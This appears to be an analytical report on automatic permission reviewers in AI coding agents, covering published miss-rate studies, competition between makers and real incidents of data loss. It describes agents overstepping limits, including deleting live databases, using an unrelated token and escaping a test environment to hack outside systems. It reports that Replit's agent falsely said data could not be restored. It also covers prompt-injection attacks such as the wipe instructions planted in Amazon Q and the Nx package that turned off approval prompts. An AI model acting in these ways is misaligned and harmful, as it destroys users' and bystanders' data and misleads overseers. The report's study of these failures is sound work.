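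Stronger models did not reliably improve the reviewers, although Trębacz and colleagues had found that more powerful models were better at spotting risk and judging what users wanted. When Yang and colleagues replaced each reviewer with a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to do the second stage of the review, and Claude Code blocks any action that gets no verdict. It therefore also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another set of tasks, up from 23.

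The samples are small, especially for Claude Code. Its reviewer was also inconsistent, missing 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds with the original requests. The true miss rate on tasks like these could easily be 40% or 70%, but it is very unlikely to be as low as 17%.

Yang and colleagues tested the version of Claude Code's reviewer that works through requests sent from the user's machine. By November, Anthropic was moving the check to its servers, and the new version may do better or worse. The researchers also set Codex to request approval for sandboxed commands that change something, which it normally runs without review.

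### How both sets of results can be right

The makers mostly tested whether a reviewer detects dangerous actions, while Yang and colleagues tested whether it detects actions that go beyond the user's request. A reviewer that is good at detecting danger can still approve the deletion of a colleague's old files, because the command itself looks normal. Anthropic's March figure comes from a test that combines elements of both. It used 52 real overeager actions that someone had objected to, and when the reviewer missed one, it had usually misjudged what the user had agreed to.

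A reviewer's overall miss rate depends on the mix of harmful actions it checks. As a rough illustration, if Claude Code's reviewer misses 11% of plainly dangerous actions and 54% of those that break an unstated rule, it would miss about 15% of all harmful actions when one in ten breaks an unstated rule, and about 33% when half do. Nobody has published the real mix. Yang and colleagues' tasks deliberately left the limits vague, so they contain far more violations of unstated rules than ordinary work does.

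The false-block rates differ for a similar reason. Anthropic measured its 0.4% on ordinary tool calls by its staff, most of them presumably harmless, while Yang and colleagues measured their 37% on permitted deletions, cancellations and restarts, which are much harder to tell apart from harmful ones.

The products also differ in what they are meant to block. In one round with the limits stated, Codex's reviewer rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, nearly always because the damage would be small or reversible. This is close to what OpenAI says the reviewer should do. Part of Codex's high miss rate therefore reflects a policy of allowing minor violations, which users whose files are deleted might not want.

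The failure is harder to excuse in Claude Code, because Anthropic's stated rule is that anything the agent chooses for itself is unauthorised until the user authorises it. Applied strictly, that rule would have stopped the agent from deleting a colleague's files, but it would also have stopped many actions that the user wanted. The reviewer was already blocking more than a third of those.

Asking the user would solve the problem better than a stricter reviewer, since often only the user knows the missing rule. Users who read approval prompts can state the rule then, although most seem not to read them. Automatic review removes most of these prompts, and Claude Code's version also encourages the agent to continue without asking what the user meant. Automatic review therefore protects inattentive users from obvious dangers but gives attentive users fewer chances to supply the rule.

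Users can partly make up for this by stating limits in advance. Claude Code's reviewer also receives the project's file of standing instructions, and it treats a remark such as "don't push" as a reason to block. Anthropic warns that the reviewer can lose such a remark when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space, but a formal rule in the settings doesn't have this weakness. Yang and colleagues took their limits from the answer key, though, while a real user would have to think of them all.

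### Harm hidden inside an ordinary command

Willison had raised a different objection the day after Anthropic announced its new default. A project's instructions might tell the agent to install a helper package as a normal step before running the tests, and the package might steal everything it can reach. Willison wrote that he was "not sure how any version of auto mode could protect against" this. The command matches the user's request, and the reviewer never sees the harmful code inside the package.

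Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured this weakness in October. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites important files. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Without a reviewer, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 62.7% under Claude Code's automatic review. On a broader set of 682 tasks, where the danger was often easier to see, the rates were 19.7% without a reviewer and 14.8% with automatic review.

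Wu, Chen and colleagues did not quite test the product that Anthropic sells. They used a Chinese model as the agent and an OpenAI model as the reviewer, and they did the runs without a reviewer outside Claude Code. But if two commands are identical and only the hidden code differs, even a better model that sees only the command has to allow both or block both.

The paper's remedy is to run the command before reviewing it. The system saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command with the network disconnected and records which files it reads and changes and what it tries to contact. A reviewer then compares these effects with the user's request. If the reviewer rejects the command, the system restores the saved copy. When this system replaced the normal reviewer in Claude Code, using the same models, harmful outcomes in the hidden-tool tasks fell from 62.7% to 6.9%. It blocked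 2% of the harmless twins. In the paper's test software, a review took about three seconds, no longer than one without the trial run, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

A trial run would probably have exposed a package like the one Willison describes, because it would have shown the package reading passwords and trying to contact a stranger's server. But malicious code can detect a test or delay its attack, and neither set of tasks included an attacker who tried this. A trial run also can't retrieve data that has already left the machine, so it has to block network traffic or send it through a controlled channel.

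The products protect only partly against harmful code. Claude Code's reviewer examines code the agent wrote, so the agent can't hide a dangerous command in a script and then run the script. But by default it allows any package the project already lists, so it offers no protection if a listed package is malicious, as the tampered release of axios was. Cursor's reviewer can read a script that is already in the project, but not a package the agent hasn't downloaded yet. In Codex, a harmful tool that damages only the project's own files would not normally trigger a review.

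A sandbox protects better against theft. In recent versions of Claude Code, a sandboxed command can reach only the addresses that the agent named and the reviewer approved for that command. A malicious package could still read a password but would have trouble sending it anywhere. However, Claude Code leaves the sandbox off by default.

### Who measures safety, and what can buyers check?

The makers produced or paid for most of the favourable figures. Anthropic ran the March tests, hired the testers through a vendor, graded the production sessions and commissioned Trajectory Labs. It also worked with Apollo Research, though Apollo kept some of its attacks secret. OpenAI and Cursor tested their own reviewers. The least favourable figures come from university researchers, who have no product to sell but may get more attention for finding failures than for confirming that a product works.

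The makers' figures may still be accurate. Anthropic published a 17% miss rate that it could have withheld, and OpenAI reported that its own testers had misled its reviewer into approving commands. But each company chose what to test and what to publish. The August announcement, for instance, gives no new false-block rate, so we can't tell whether the improvement against Apollo's attacks came with more false blocks. Anthropic paid for the only direct comparison of Claude Code's and Codex's resistance to prompt injection that a maker has published, and Claude Code did better in it.

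Both companies also tell buyers not to rely on automatic review alone. In their documentation, Anthropic writes that automatic review "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI writes that it is "not a deterministic security guarantee".

Buyers can inspect much about the reviewers themselves. OpenAI publishes the instructions and source code for Codex's reviewer, and Codex keeps records of its reviews on the user's machine. Claude Code can print its full list of rules and show which actions it recently blocked, although in most sessions the agent receives only the rule that applied, without a written explanation. Companies can adapt the rules of both products. Anthropic is moving the review to its servers, but its published description of what the reviewer receives covers only the older kind of check, which buyers can still select in the settings.

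None of this shows what share of harmful actions a reviewer misses. The products list the actions they blocked, so a buyer can count false blocks within days. A harmful action that the reviewer approved looks like any other approved action until someone finds the damage. To measure misses, a buyer has to plant harmful actions and count how many the reviewer approves. Yang and colleagues have published their code, as have Wu, Chen and colleagues, so a large company could run such tests before choosing a product. But it would need to repeat them whenever a maker changed the model or the rules, and a small business doesn't have the staff or time for this testing.

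## How much of the change in defaults is due to competition?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor each released an automatic reviewer within about ten weeks in the spring of 2026. Cursor immediately made its reviewer the default for new users, and Anthropic changed the default for most Claude Code users in August. A company whose agent keeps stopping for approval may lose users to a rival whose agent doesn't, so competition could explain both the releases and the new defaults.

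There are at least three possible explanations for the change in defaults besides competition, and they lead to different predictions. Users may have wanted fewer prompts regardless of what rivals offered. Models may have become good enough to review actions. Or makers may have wanted their agents to work longer without stopping, because longer runs use more of the computing that makers sell.

| Explanation | Timing | Order | Price of the reviewer | Who gets the change first |
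|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Soon after a rival moves | Looser defaults first, safeguards later | The maker absorbs it | Customers who can leave most easily |
| User demand | Once many users have found ways around the prompts | No clear prediction | Users are willing to pay | Users who complain or bypass most |
| Better models and safeguards | When the reviewer passes its tests, whatever rivals do | Safeguards first | No clear prediction | The maker's own staff, then customers with the least to lose |
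| Revenue from longer runs | When models can work alone for hours | No clear prediction | The maker charges for it | Customers who pay by usage |

### Did the makers follow each other?

Copying could explain why three companies made similar releases within ten weeks, but the dates would be just as close together if all three had needed the same improvement in models before they could release, or had heard the same complaint from users.

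OpenAI may well have started work before it saw Anthropic's product. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on requests that OpenAI's staff had approved in March, the month Anthropic released its own reviewer. By the end of April, sessions with OpenAI's reviewer accounted for most of the text that the Codex desktop app processed inside the company. A company could copy an idea, test it and get its staff to use it in a month or two, but an earlier start seems more likely. An earlier start wouldn't rule out rivalry, because companies also try to anticipate what their rivals will do.

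Later events are a better test of competition's effect. If competition determined the defaults, OpenAI and Microsoft should have followed Cursor's change in May or Anthropic's in August. Neither seems to have done so by November. Codex's sandbox already let most actions run without a prompt, so its default interrupted users less often than Claude Code's old one, and OpenAI had less to gain from a change.

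Anthropic's five-month wait also suggests that companies weren't simply racing each other. Anthropic spent some of that time testing and strengthening its reviewer, work that a company desperate to keep up with rivals would have been tempted to skip.

But improvements in the reviewer don't fully explain why Anthropic changed the default in August. Anthropic asked whether automatic review was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. That standard was low, since its paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The March version of the reviewer would very probably have met it too, although Anthropic may not yet have known how badly people did.

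User demand for fewer prompts was also growing before August, as more Claude Code users wrote rules to avoid them. Gomes and McPeak report that some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen about 40% of their agents' actions blocked. Those customers would have wanted a change even if Cursor had no competitors.

Some companies adopted Anthropic's reviewer while it was still optional. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, used it to run research agents overnight, with finished changes ready to look at in the morning. Garner Health set it as the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic chose these examples for its announcement, so they show that some customers wanted automatic review but not how many did.

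### Who got the change first, and who paid?

Anthropic changed the default for subscribers before changing it for customers who pay by usage. We would expect the reverse order if the main aim had been to sell more usage. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the reviewer and planned to do the same for usage-based customers when their default changed.

The waived charge is weak evidence, though. According to Anthropic, the reviewer uses only a small amount of extra text per tool call, so a maker that wanted to encourage longer runs might readily waive the charge. Charging people for a check they hadn't chosen would also be awkward.

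Competition could explain why Anthropic started with subscribers, because an individual can cancel a monthly plan much faster than a large company can retrain its staff. Caution could explain it equally well, since Anthropic said that administrators needed time to review the change, and a mistake inside a large company can do more damage. Anthropic followed the same order in October, when it extended automatic review to its other apps. Cursor started with new users, who are the most likely to be comparing products, but a company that didn't want to override existing settings would also start with them.

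Revenue from longer runs may still have played a part. Anthropic said in its announcement that automatic review makes it more practical to leave models built for long tasks, such as Claude Opus 5, running for hours. In October 2026 the company filed a prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares to the public. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and that some of those agreements require minimum payments whatever the demand. A company with such commitments gains when agents use the computing it must pay for anyway.

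However, customers may not accept the bills. The research company Forrester warns in *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* that Claude Code quickly becomes expensive for businesses that don't manage their usage, and that some have already cut back. Forrester expected Anthropic to prioritize lowering the cost of Claude Code over making it more capable in the near term. If that is right, Anthropic can't profit for long from longer runs unless customers think the work is worth the money.

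### Does automatic review make users more productive?

A maker has a strong commercial reason to switch to automatic review if it helps users finish more work. Anthropic reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, people who use automatic review complete about 25% more pull requests than those who don't.

Users chose whether to turn on automatic review, so this comparison doesn't show that it caused the difference. Suppose that heavy users finish 20 pull requests a month and light users finish 10, with or without automatic review. If half of the people who turned it on were heavy users, compared with a fifth of everyone else, people with automatic review would average 15 and the others 12, a 25% difference that automatic review did not cause.

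The number of pull requests is also an imperfect measure of output, because an agent that works alone might split the same job into more pieces, or produce changes that colleagues later have to fix. Anthropic could get a much better answer by giving automatic review to a random half of new accounts and comparing what the two halves produced.

OpenAI gives a similar reason but doesn't estimate the gain. Trębacz and colleagues write that waiting for approval has "large productivity costs", and that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with the reviewer. Fewer stops should save time, but how much depends on what the user is doing while the agent works. A programmer who checks on the agent every few minutes loses little time when it stops for approval, but an agent left running overnight may stop at its first request.

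These doubts matter less for explaining why the makers acted. A manager who believed the 25% figure would have expected a rival to gain the same advantage by removing prompts. The belief could therefore have created competitive pressure even if it was wrong.

### What the companies have said about rivals

Neither OpenAI's account of its reviewer nor Cursor's mentions a competitor. Anthropic's announcement names Codex, but only to report that attacks succeeded against it and failed against Claude Code. The companies present the change as a gain in productivity and safety, which we would expect whether or not they were worried about rivals.

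AI companies are more open about competition when they discuss the models themselves. Mills reports that Anthropic, in its prospectus, says its success depends in large part on developing the best frontier models. Anthropic also warns that the models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning isn't an admission that Anthropic has already released something too early. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve its own AI.

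In June 2026 Anthropic acknowledged the pressure more directly. The Internet Governance Project (2026) quotes it as saying that without global coordination, companies would have to make hard decisions about safety under competitive pressure. Quartz (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that a pause by one company would change who leads the field without giving society the wider deliberation it needs. Anthropic added that a company could gain the lead by secretly continuing during a pause, so companies would need a way to check on each other. This is the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues described in 2019.

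Some OpenAI staff agree. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, who wrote that companies must coordinate to slow down. This testimony shows that people at the two largest makers think rivals affect their companies' safety decisions, though none of it is about approval prompts.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

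Anthropic's clearest policy change under competitive pressure came in February 2026, a month before it released its automatic reviewer. The policy covers catastrophic risks, such as models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and does not directly affect what Claude Code may do without asking.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the safeguards that more capable models would need. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and separated the measures Anthropic would take regardless of what others did from those it recommended for the whole industry.

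In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others that the risk was real. The political climate had turned against regulation. And a company would struggle to meet the strictest requirements alone. As an example, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described the highest standard for protecting a model from theft as "currently not possible".

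In other statements, Anthropic gave competition more weight. According to Firstpost, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the underlying argument that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

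Competition was one of Anthropic's stated reasons, and it is closely connected to the difficulty of meeting the requirements. If a company without rivals couldn't meet a security standard, it could wait until it was able to, but a company has much more to lose by waiting when others are catching up.

A company may be right that a pause would only help less careful companies, but it could use the same argument to justify almost any loosening of its safeguards. The maker of a coding agent could similarly argue that strict permission prompts merely drive programmers to a rival's bypass mode. Whether we should believe such an argument depends on what the company does with the customers it keeps, especially whether its safeguards remain better than those of the rivals it was worried about.

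### Less time for outside testers

Competition may also be reducing the time for testing. In July 2026, some outside testers had far less time to study new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Axios doesn't say how common this was.

It also describes problems that a slower race wouldn't necessarily solve. Larger tests need more computing power than many testers can afford. Testers often share one connection to a model and quickly reach its usage limit. Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Lawrence Chan, who used to work for the testing organisation METR, told Axios that testers depend on companies for voluntary access and so "have to stay on their good side". Chan thought this dependence led to both short testing periods and limited access.

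These reports are about new models. A maker can change a permission default without any outside test, so a shortage of testing time would have delayed the new defaults only if the makers had chosen to wait for tests. Anthropic commissioned outside tests before its August change, but it decided what to test and when to stop.

### When makers chose the slower option

Makers sometimes give up time or convenience for security, so competition does not always defeat caution. OpenAI removed the `--full-auto` option from Codex in August, even though many people's scripts relied on it. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords outside the user's company. A user with a good reason to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. This is inconvenient for users, but a leak would usually hurt the paying customer most, and a maker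 has good commercial reasons to prevent that.

Both companies also slowed other work after their models broke into outside systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Product teams paused new features, and each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old work. Anthropic also suspended some riskier kinds of training for several weeks, and OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour.

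Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step. But he wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and serious preventive controls still seemed to him to be missing. Anthropic still changed Claude Code's default in August, within weeks of disclosing the first of the incidents. It regarded the change as a safety improvement, so from its point of view there was no reason to wait.

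In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. No incident had forced the delay, which he said was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also paused model launches and would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make later models more capable. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that more than 100 technical employees moved to safety projects.

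Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead in a six-week delay. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. The delay shows that a company can accept a real competitive disadvantage even when its rivals have promised nothing in return. But it is a much smaller step than the open-ended pause Anthropic had once promised, and it didn't affect any product already on sale.

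Competition can also encourage safety. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Amodei on how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then tend to become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this approach but worries that some candidates praise the practice just to get the job.

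Makers of coding agents could compete for customers in the same way. Anthropic's published comparison with Codex gives OpenAI a commercial reason to make Codex more resistant to prompt injection, but much less reason to reduce errors the comparison didn't measure, such as deleting more files than the user intended.

### What would a maker without rivals have done?

A company with no competitors would probably still have introduced automatic review, because its users would have disliked permission prompts and bypassed them, and better models would have made an alternative possible. It would also have earned more from agents that could finish long tasks alone. The evidence that this revenue was a separate motive is weaker, because Anthropic changed the default last for customers who pay by usage.

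The effect of competition is harder to separate from that of user demand. A company has more reason to care about annoyed users when they can easily switch to another agent, so competition could have brought the change forward or led Anthropic to waive the charge. We can't determine the size of its effect from the dates and prices alone.

Sales figures give some reason to doubt that rivals forced the change. Anthropic loosened Claude Code's default halfway through the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI kept asking users for approval. If a stricter default had driven away many customers, OpenAI should have had the worse quarter. But Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic struggled compared with OpenAI, although Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45% in three months. Mowshowitz's explanations include disappointing models, a strong new model from OpenAI and rules about keeping customers' data, but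 not permission prompts. The sales figures cover everything the companies sell, so they could hide a small effect on coding agents.

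## What have security incidents cost the makers of the agents?

Coding agents have deleted databases, source code and backups, but it is hard to find a maker that lost many customers as a result. The makers' visible costs have been small refunds and, after incidents that drew wide attention, some engineering work. In other cases the user or another company paid for the repair.

### Replit's deleted database

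Replit sells an agent that builds and hosts whole applications for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent to stop making changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated this eleven times in capital letters.

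Those warnings were only text in a conversation. Replit had no setting to enforce a freeze, and no mode in which a user could discuss plans with the agent without it being able to change anything. By default, each app used a single database for both testing and live data, which Lemkin had not realised. The agent therefore needed no special permission to delete live records.

It then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data. He recovered it, so his lasting loss was mostly time. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and, NDTV reported, promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". The refund was probably modest, since CPO Magazine reports that Lemkin had spent $607 on usage in about a week, on top of a plan that cost $25 or $35 a month.

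Replit also changed its product. Within 72 hours Masad announced that each app would get separate databases for development and live use, and that the agent could change only the development database by default. He also announced a planning-only mode and better tools for restoring old versions. According to Replit's 2026 documentation, a published app still uses the production database while the editor uses the development one. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that there was still no way to enforce a code freeze.

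Within days, SFist (2025) reported that Lemkin was still using Replit and had praised its "mega improvements". By late 2025, according to SaaStr (2025), he had built more than ten live apps with it, and he described the agent as part of his team. Replit turned his experience into a case study to attract other customers.

Replit's sales kept growing too. *Replit at $106M ARR*, by Sacra, a research firm that estimates private companies' revenue, put Replit's annualized revenue at $16 million at the end of 2024 and $106 million in June 2025, the month before the incident. *Replit passes $500M/year* (Asplund, 2026) gives later Sacra estimates of $300 million at the end of 2025 and $525 million in April 2026. Investors valued Replit at $3 billion around the time of the incident. *Replit Secures $400M Series D Round at $9B Valuation* (Bowden, 2026) reports that they valued it at $9 billion by March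 2026.

The incident may still have cost Replit some revenue. Revenue was growing by about 35% a month just before it, and by an average of about 19% a month over the next half-year. But few companies can keep growing by 35% a month. Replit also added more revenue in the second half of 2025 (about $194 million) than in the first ($90 million), so new customers more than replaced any that the incident drove away.

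### The malicious prompt in Amazon Q

In the same month, an attacker added instructions to Amazon's coding assistant that told it to destroy users' files. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* says the attacker submitted a change to the assistant's public code from an ordinary account and somehow obtained administrator access. The attacker inserted the instructions on July 13, and Amazon shipped them on July 17 in version 1.84.0 of the Amazon Q extension for Visual Studio Code. Users had installed the extension more than 950,000 times.

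In the planted text, the attacker told the agent that it had access to the file system and a command shell, and that its goal was to return the computer to a near-factory state. Amazon's cloud division, AWS (2025), found that a syntax error stopped the code from running. AWS replaced the stolen credentials, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. The attacker told 404 Media (*Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*) that the aim was to expose Amazon's "security theater", and claimed to have made the code defective on purpose.

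The attacker also wanted to see whether Amazon would admit the problem publicly. SC Media reports that 404 Media broke the story on a Wednesday morning and AWS published its security notice that evening. McLaughlin concluded in The Information that AWS had failed this test. AWS said that no customer had lost data.

Customers lost nothing in this case, so we can't calculate the maker's share of the loss. But Amazon's release process had failed completely, and only an error in the attacker's code, deliberate or not, protected users. If customers judge a maker by the damage they suffer, a failure like this costs the maker almost nothing.

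Amazon's assistant also had a permissive default at the time. In October, AWS acknowledged in *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) that the assistant could run commands such as `find`, `grep` and `echo` without asking the user, so hidden instructions in a file could make it misuse them. AWS was responding to reports on Johann Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red.

A month after the Amazon attack, criminals published tampered versions of Nx, a tool that JavaScript programmers use to build their projects. A set-up script in the package looked for coding agents on the victim's computer, including Claude Code and Amazon Q, started them with approval prompts turned off, and had them search for files that might hold passwords or cryptocurrency keys. Neither the agents' defaults nor the victims' own settings made a difference, because the malicious script could turn off the prompts itself. People would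 naturally blame the attackers or the compromised package for such a theft, so it posed little risk to the reputations of the agents' makers.

### PocketOS loses its database in nine seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage bookings and payments. On April 24, 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine task in a test environment. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request that deleted the live database and appeared to delete the backups as well.

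By both accounts, the token could do far more than Crane needed, but Crane and Railway disagree about why. Crane says he created it only to manage web addresses, that Railway never warned him it could delete data, and that Railway's tokens had no limits. Replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the company did offer tokens limited to one project or workspace, but this one had access to the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path produced a token with too much access.

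We know less about Cursor's part in the failure. Crane says that he had set explicit safety rules for the project and that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but he doesn't say which run mode was on. The deletion was a `curl` command to an outside server, so a sandbox that blocked that server would have stopped it. If Cursor had shown an approval prompt, a user who read it carefully could also have stopped the deletion.

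The people who suffered most on the Saturday had never chosen to use an agent. Customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental businesses had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their records from payment histories, calendars and emails. He also contacted a lawyer. Railway later recovered the missing data from its own disaster backups. This took 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive had spoken to Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

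Railway also made the main repair, which was to its own product. Its dashboard already kept deleted data for 48 hours, but deletion requests sent by a program took effect immediately. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to these requests and delayed the deletion of backups too. Tom's Hardware wrote that Railway seemed to be admitting some of the blame, although Railway's chief executive described the cause as a "rogue customer AI" with a token that had full permissions.

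Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment but reported no reply from either. A month later, Cursor recommended its automatic reviewer to users. Cursor did not link the release to PocketOS in its announcements, and it may well have been building the reviewer already.

Publicity may explain why Railway acted so quickly, since Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views. Another user, persone950, asked for help on Railway's forum after deleting a live database by mistake (*Database Recovery*). An automated reply said that Railway doesn't recover data lost through a user's own actions. The cases may differ in important ways, since this user had no backup and may not have been using an agent. Still, a customer who attracted less attention than Crane could reasonably expect a slower and smaller response.

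The incident had no visible effect on Cursor's fortunes. Two days before it, *SpaceX strikes a $60 billion deal for Cursor* (Nusca, 2026) reported on plans for SpaceX to buy the company. A month after it, *Musk's xAI Warns Staffers to Limit Contact With Cursor Employees* (Bloomberg Law, 2026) described the acquisition as still possible, and a later headline listed in Stratechery's *Anysphere* reads "SpaceX Acquires Cursor". But a small effect would be impossible to see in a deal of that size. A 0.1% drop in a $60 billion price would have cost Cursor's owners $60 million, probably far more than the incident cost everyone else.

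Crane didn't turn against coding agents either. He told Leib that he was "still extremely bullish on AI" and would use it every day, but didn't say whether he would keep using Cursor.

Some Cursor users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions in 2025 over a problem much less serious than the loss of PocketOS's database. According to Fortune, a fault logged people out when they switched devices, and Cursor's AI support agent invented a policy to explain it. This annoyed many users directly, while the database loss was only a news story to nearly everyone outside PocketOS. The contrast fits the theory that customers respond most to faults they experience themselves, although a few reported cancellations are weak evidence.

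### The 48,000 files

In September 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. That post is the only source for the story, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the developer later removed it.

SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment as part of repairing software that analysed old stock-option prices. The environment contained junctions, Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent seems to have treated the junctions as real folders and followed them into the live project, where it deleted files. The deletion also damaged the project's Git history, and the developer had no remote backup.

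Neither publication says which permission mode the developer was using or reports any response from Anthropic. By September, automatic review was the default for most subscribers. It might well have allowed a command to clear out a test folder, because only the folder's contents made the command dangerous. Claude Code's sandbox was off by default and didn't work directly on Windows.

Other Reddit users criticised the developer for not keeping a backup elsewhere. The criticism was fair, but it put much of the blame on the victim. A developer who accepts that blame has less reason to cancel a subscription, and readers of the thread can think their own backups would have saved them.

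### A collection of 188 incidents

Four well-known cases may not be typical, but a larger collection suggests that deletions are common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) draws on 7,246 public records of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, from sources including incident databases, the security press and discussion forums. Halamish and Tokarev used Claude to remove irrelevant records and sort the rest, then reviewed the results by hand. This left 188 cases in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker. The largest group was 65 cases in which an agent, usually a coding agent, deleted data or code.

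Halamish and Tokarev work for Cyera, which sells data security. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) belongs to a series of articles promoting its new product for controlling AI agents, so the company has a reason to make the problem look large. The article's collection of cases also has some errors. Its three main categories add up to 218 cases instead of 188, perhaps because some cases belong to more than one. The article says PocketOS lost some data permanently, although Crane and Railway both say they recovered it. It also lists three separate accidents that each produced a bill of exactly $47,000, which may be one story retold.

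The collection also shows a sharp rise, with only 27 cases between January and November 2025 and many more from December onwards. Many more people were using agents by then, and journalists had learned to look for such stories, so we can't tell whether each session had become more dangerous. We also can't infer the true number of incidents from the count. Halamish and Tokarev argue that companies often hide leaked passwords or never notice them, and a maker loses nothing from an incident that nobody connects to its agent.

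Some incidents may have earned the makers money. In one case, a coding agent repeated a failing task for three hours and ran up $4,200 in charges. When a customer pays by usage, the company that supplies the model receives much of that money, so it gains from the failure unless it gives a refund or the customer leaves.

### When the victim was not a customer

The makers reacted much more strongly when their own tests harmed outsiders. According to Cyera, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that the models did this without human direction. Anthropic then disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered outside systems during security tests.

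These incidents led to the training pauses and the reassignment of about 150 Anthropic engineers mentioned earlier. If each engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, their work on this costs about $6 million a month, not counting delays to new features. That is far more than any maker is known to have spent on the victims of a deleted database.

This quick response is only weak evidence against the theory that makers neglect harm to strangers. OpenAI and Anthropic were running these agents themselves, so they couldn't blame a customer's settings, a missing backup or another company's access token. Breaking into another company's computers can also bring legal trouble and attention from governments. The makers therefore probably bore a much larger share of the loss than they do when a customer runs the agent. These cases show that makers can respond quickly to harm they are clearly responsible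 for, but they reveal little about how makers would treat a stranger harmed through a customer's agent.

An agent can also harm its own maker. Halamish and Tokarev describe an outage of about 13 hours in a cost-analysis service at AWS, after Amazon's agent Kiro deleted part of a live system in order to recreate it. Amazon disputed this account and blamed misconfigured access controls. Either way, Amazon had to repair its own service and deal with annoyed customers, so it had a much stronger reason to prevent a repeat than Cursor had after PocketOS.

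### What security failures cost other companies

Research on older security failures suggests that they cost companies something, but rarely enough to threaten them. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) found that companies lost an average of 2.1% of their market value within two days of announcing a breach.

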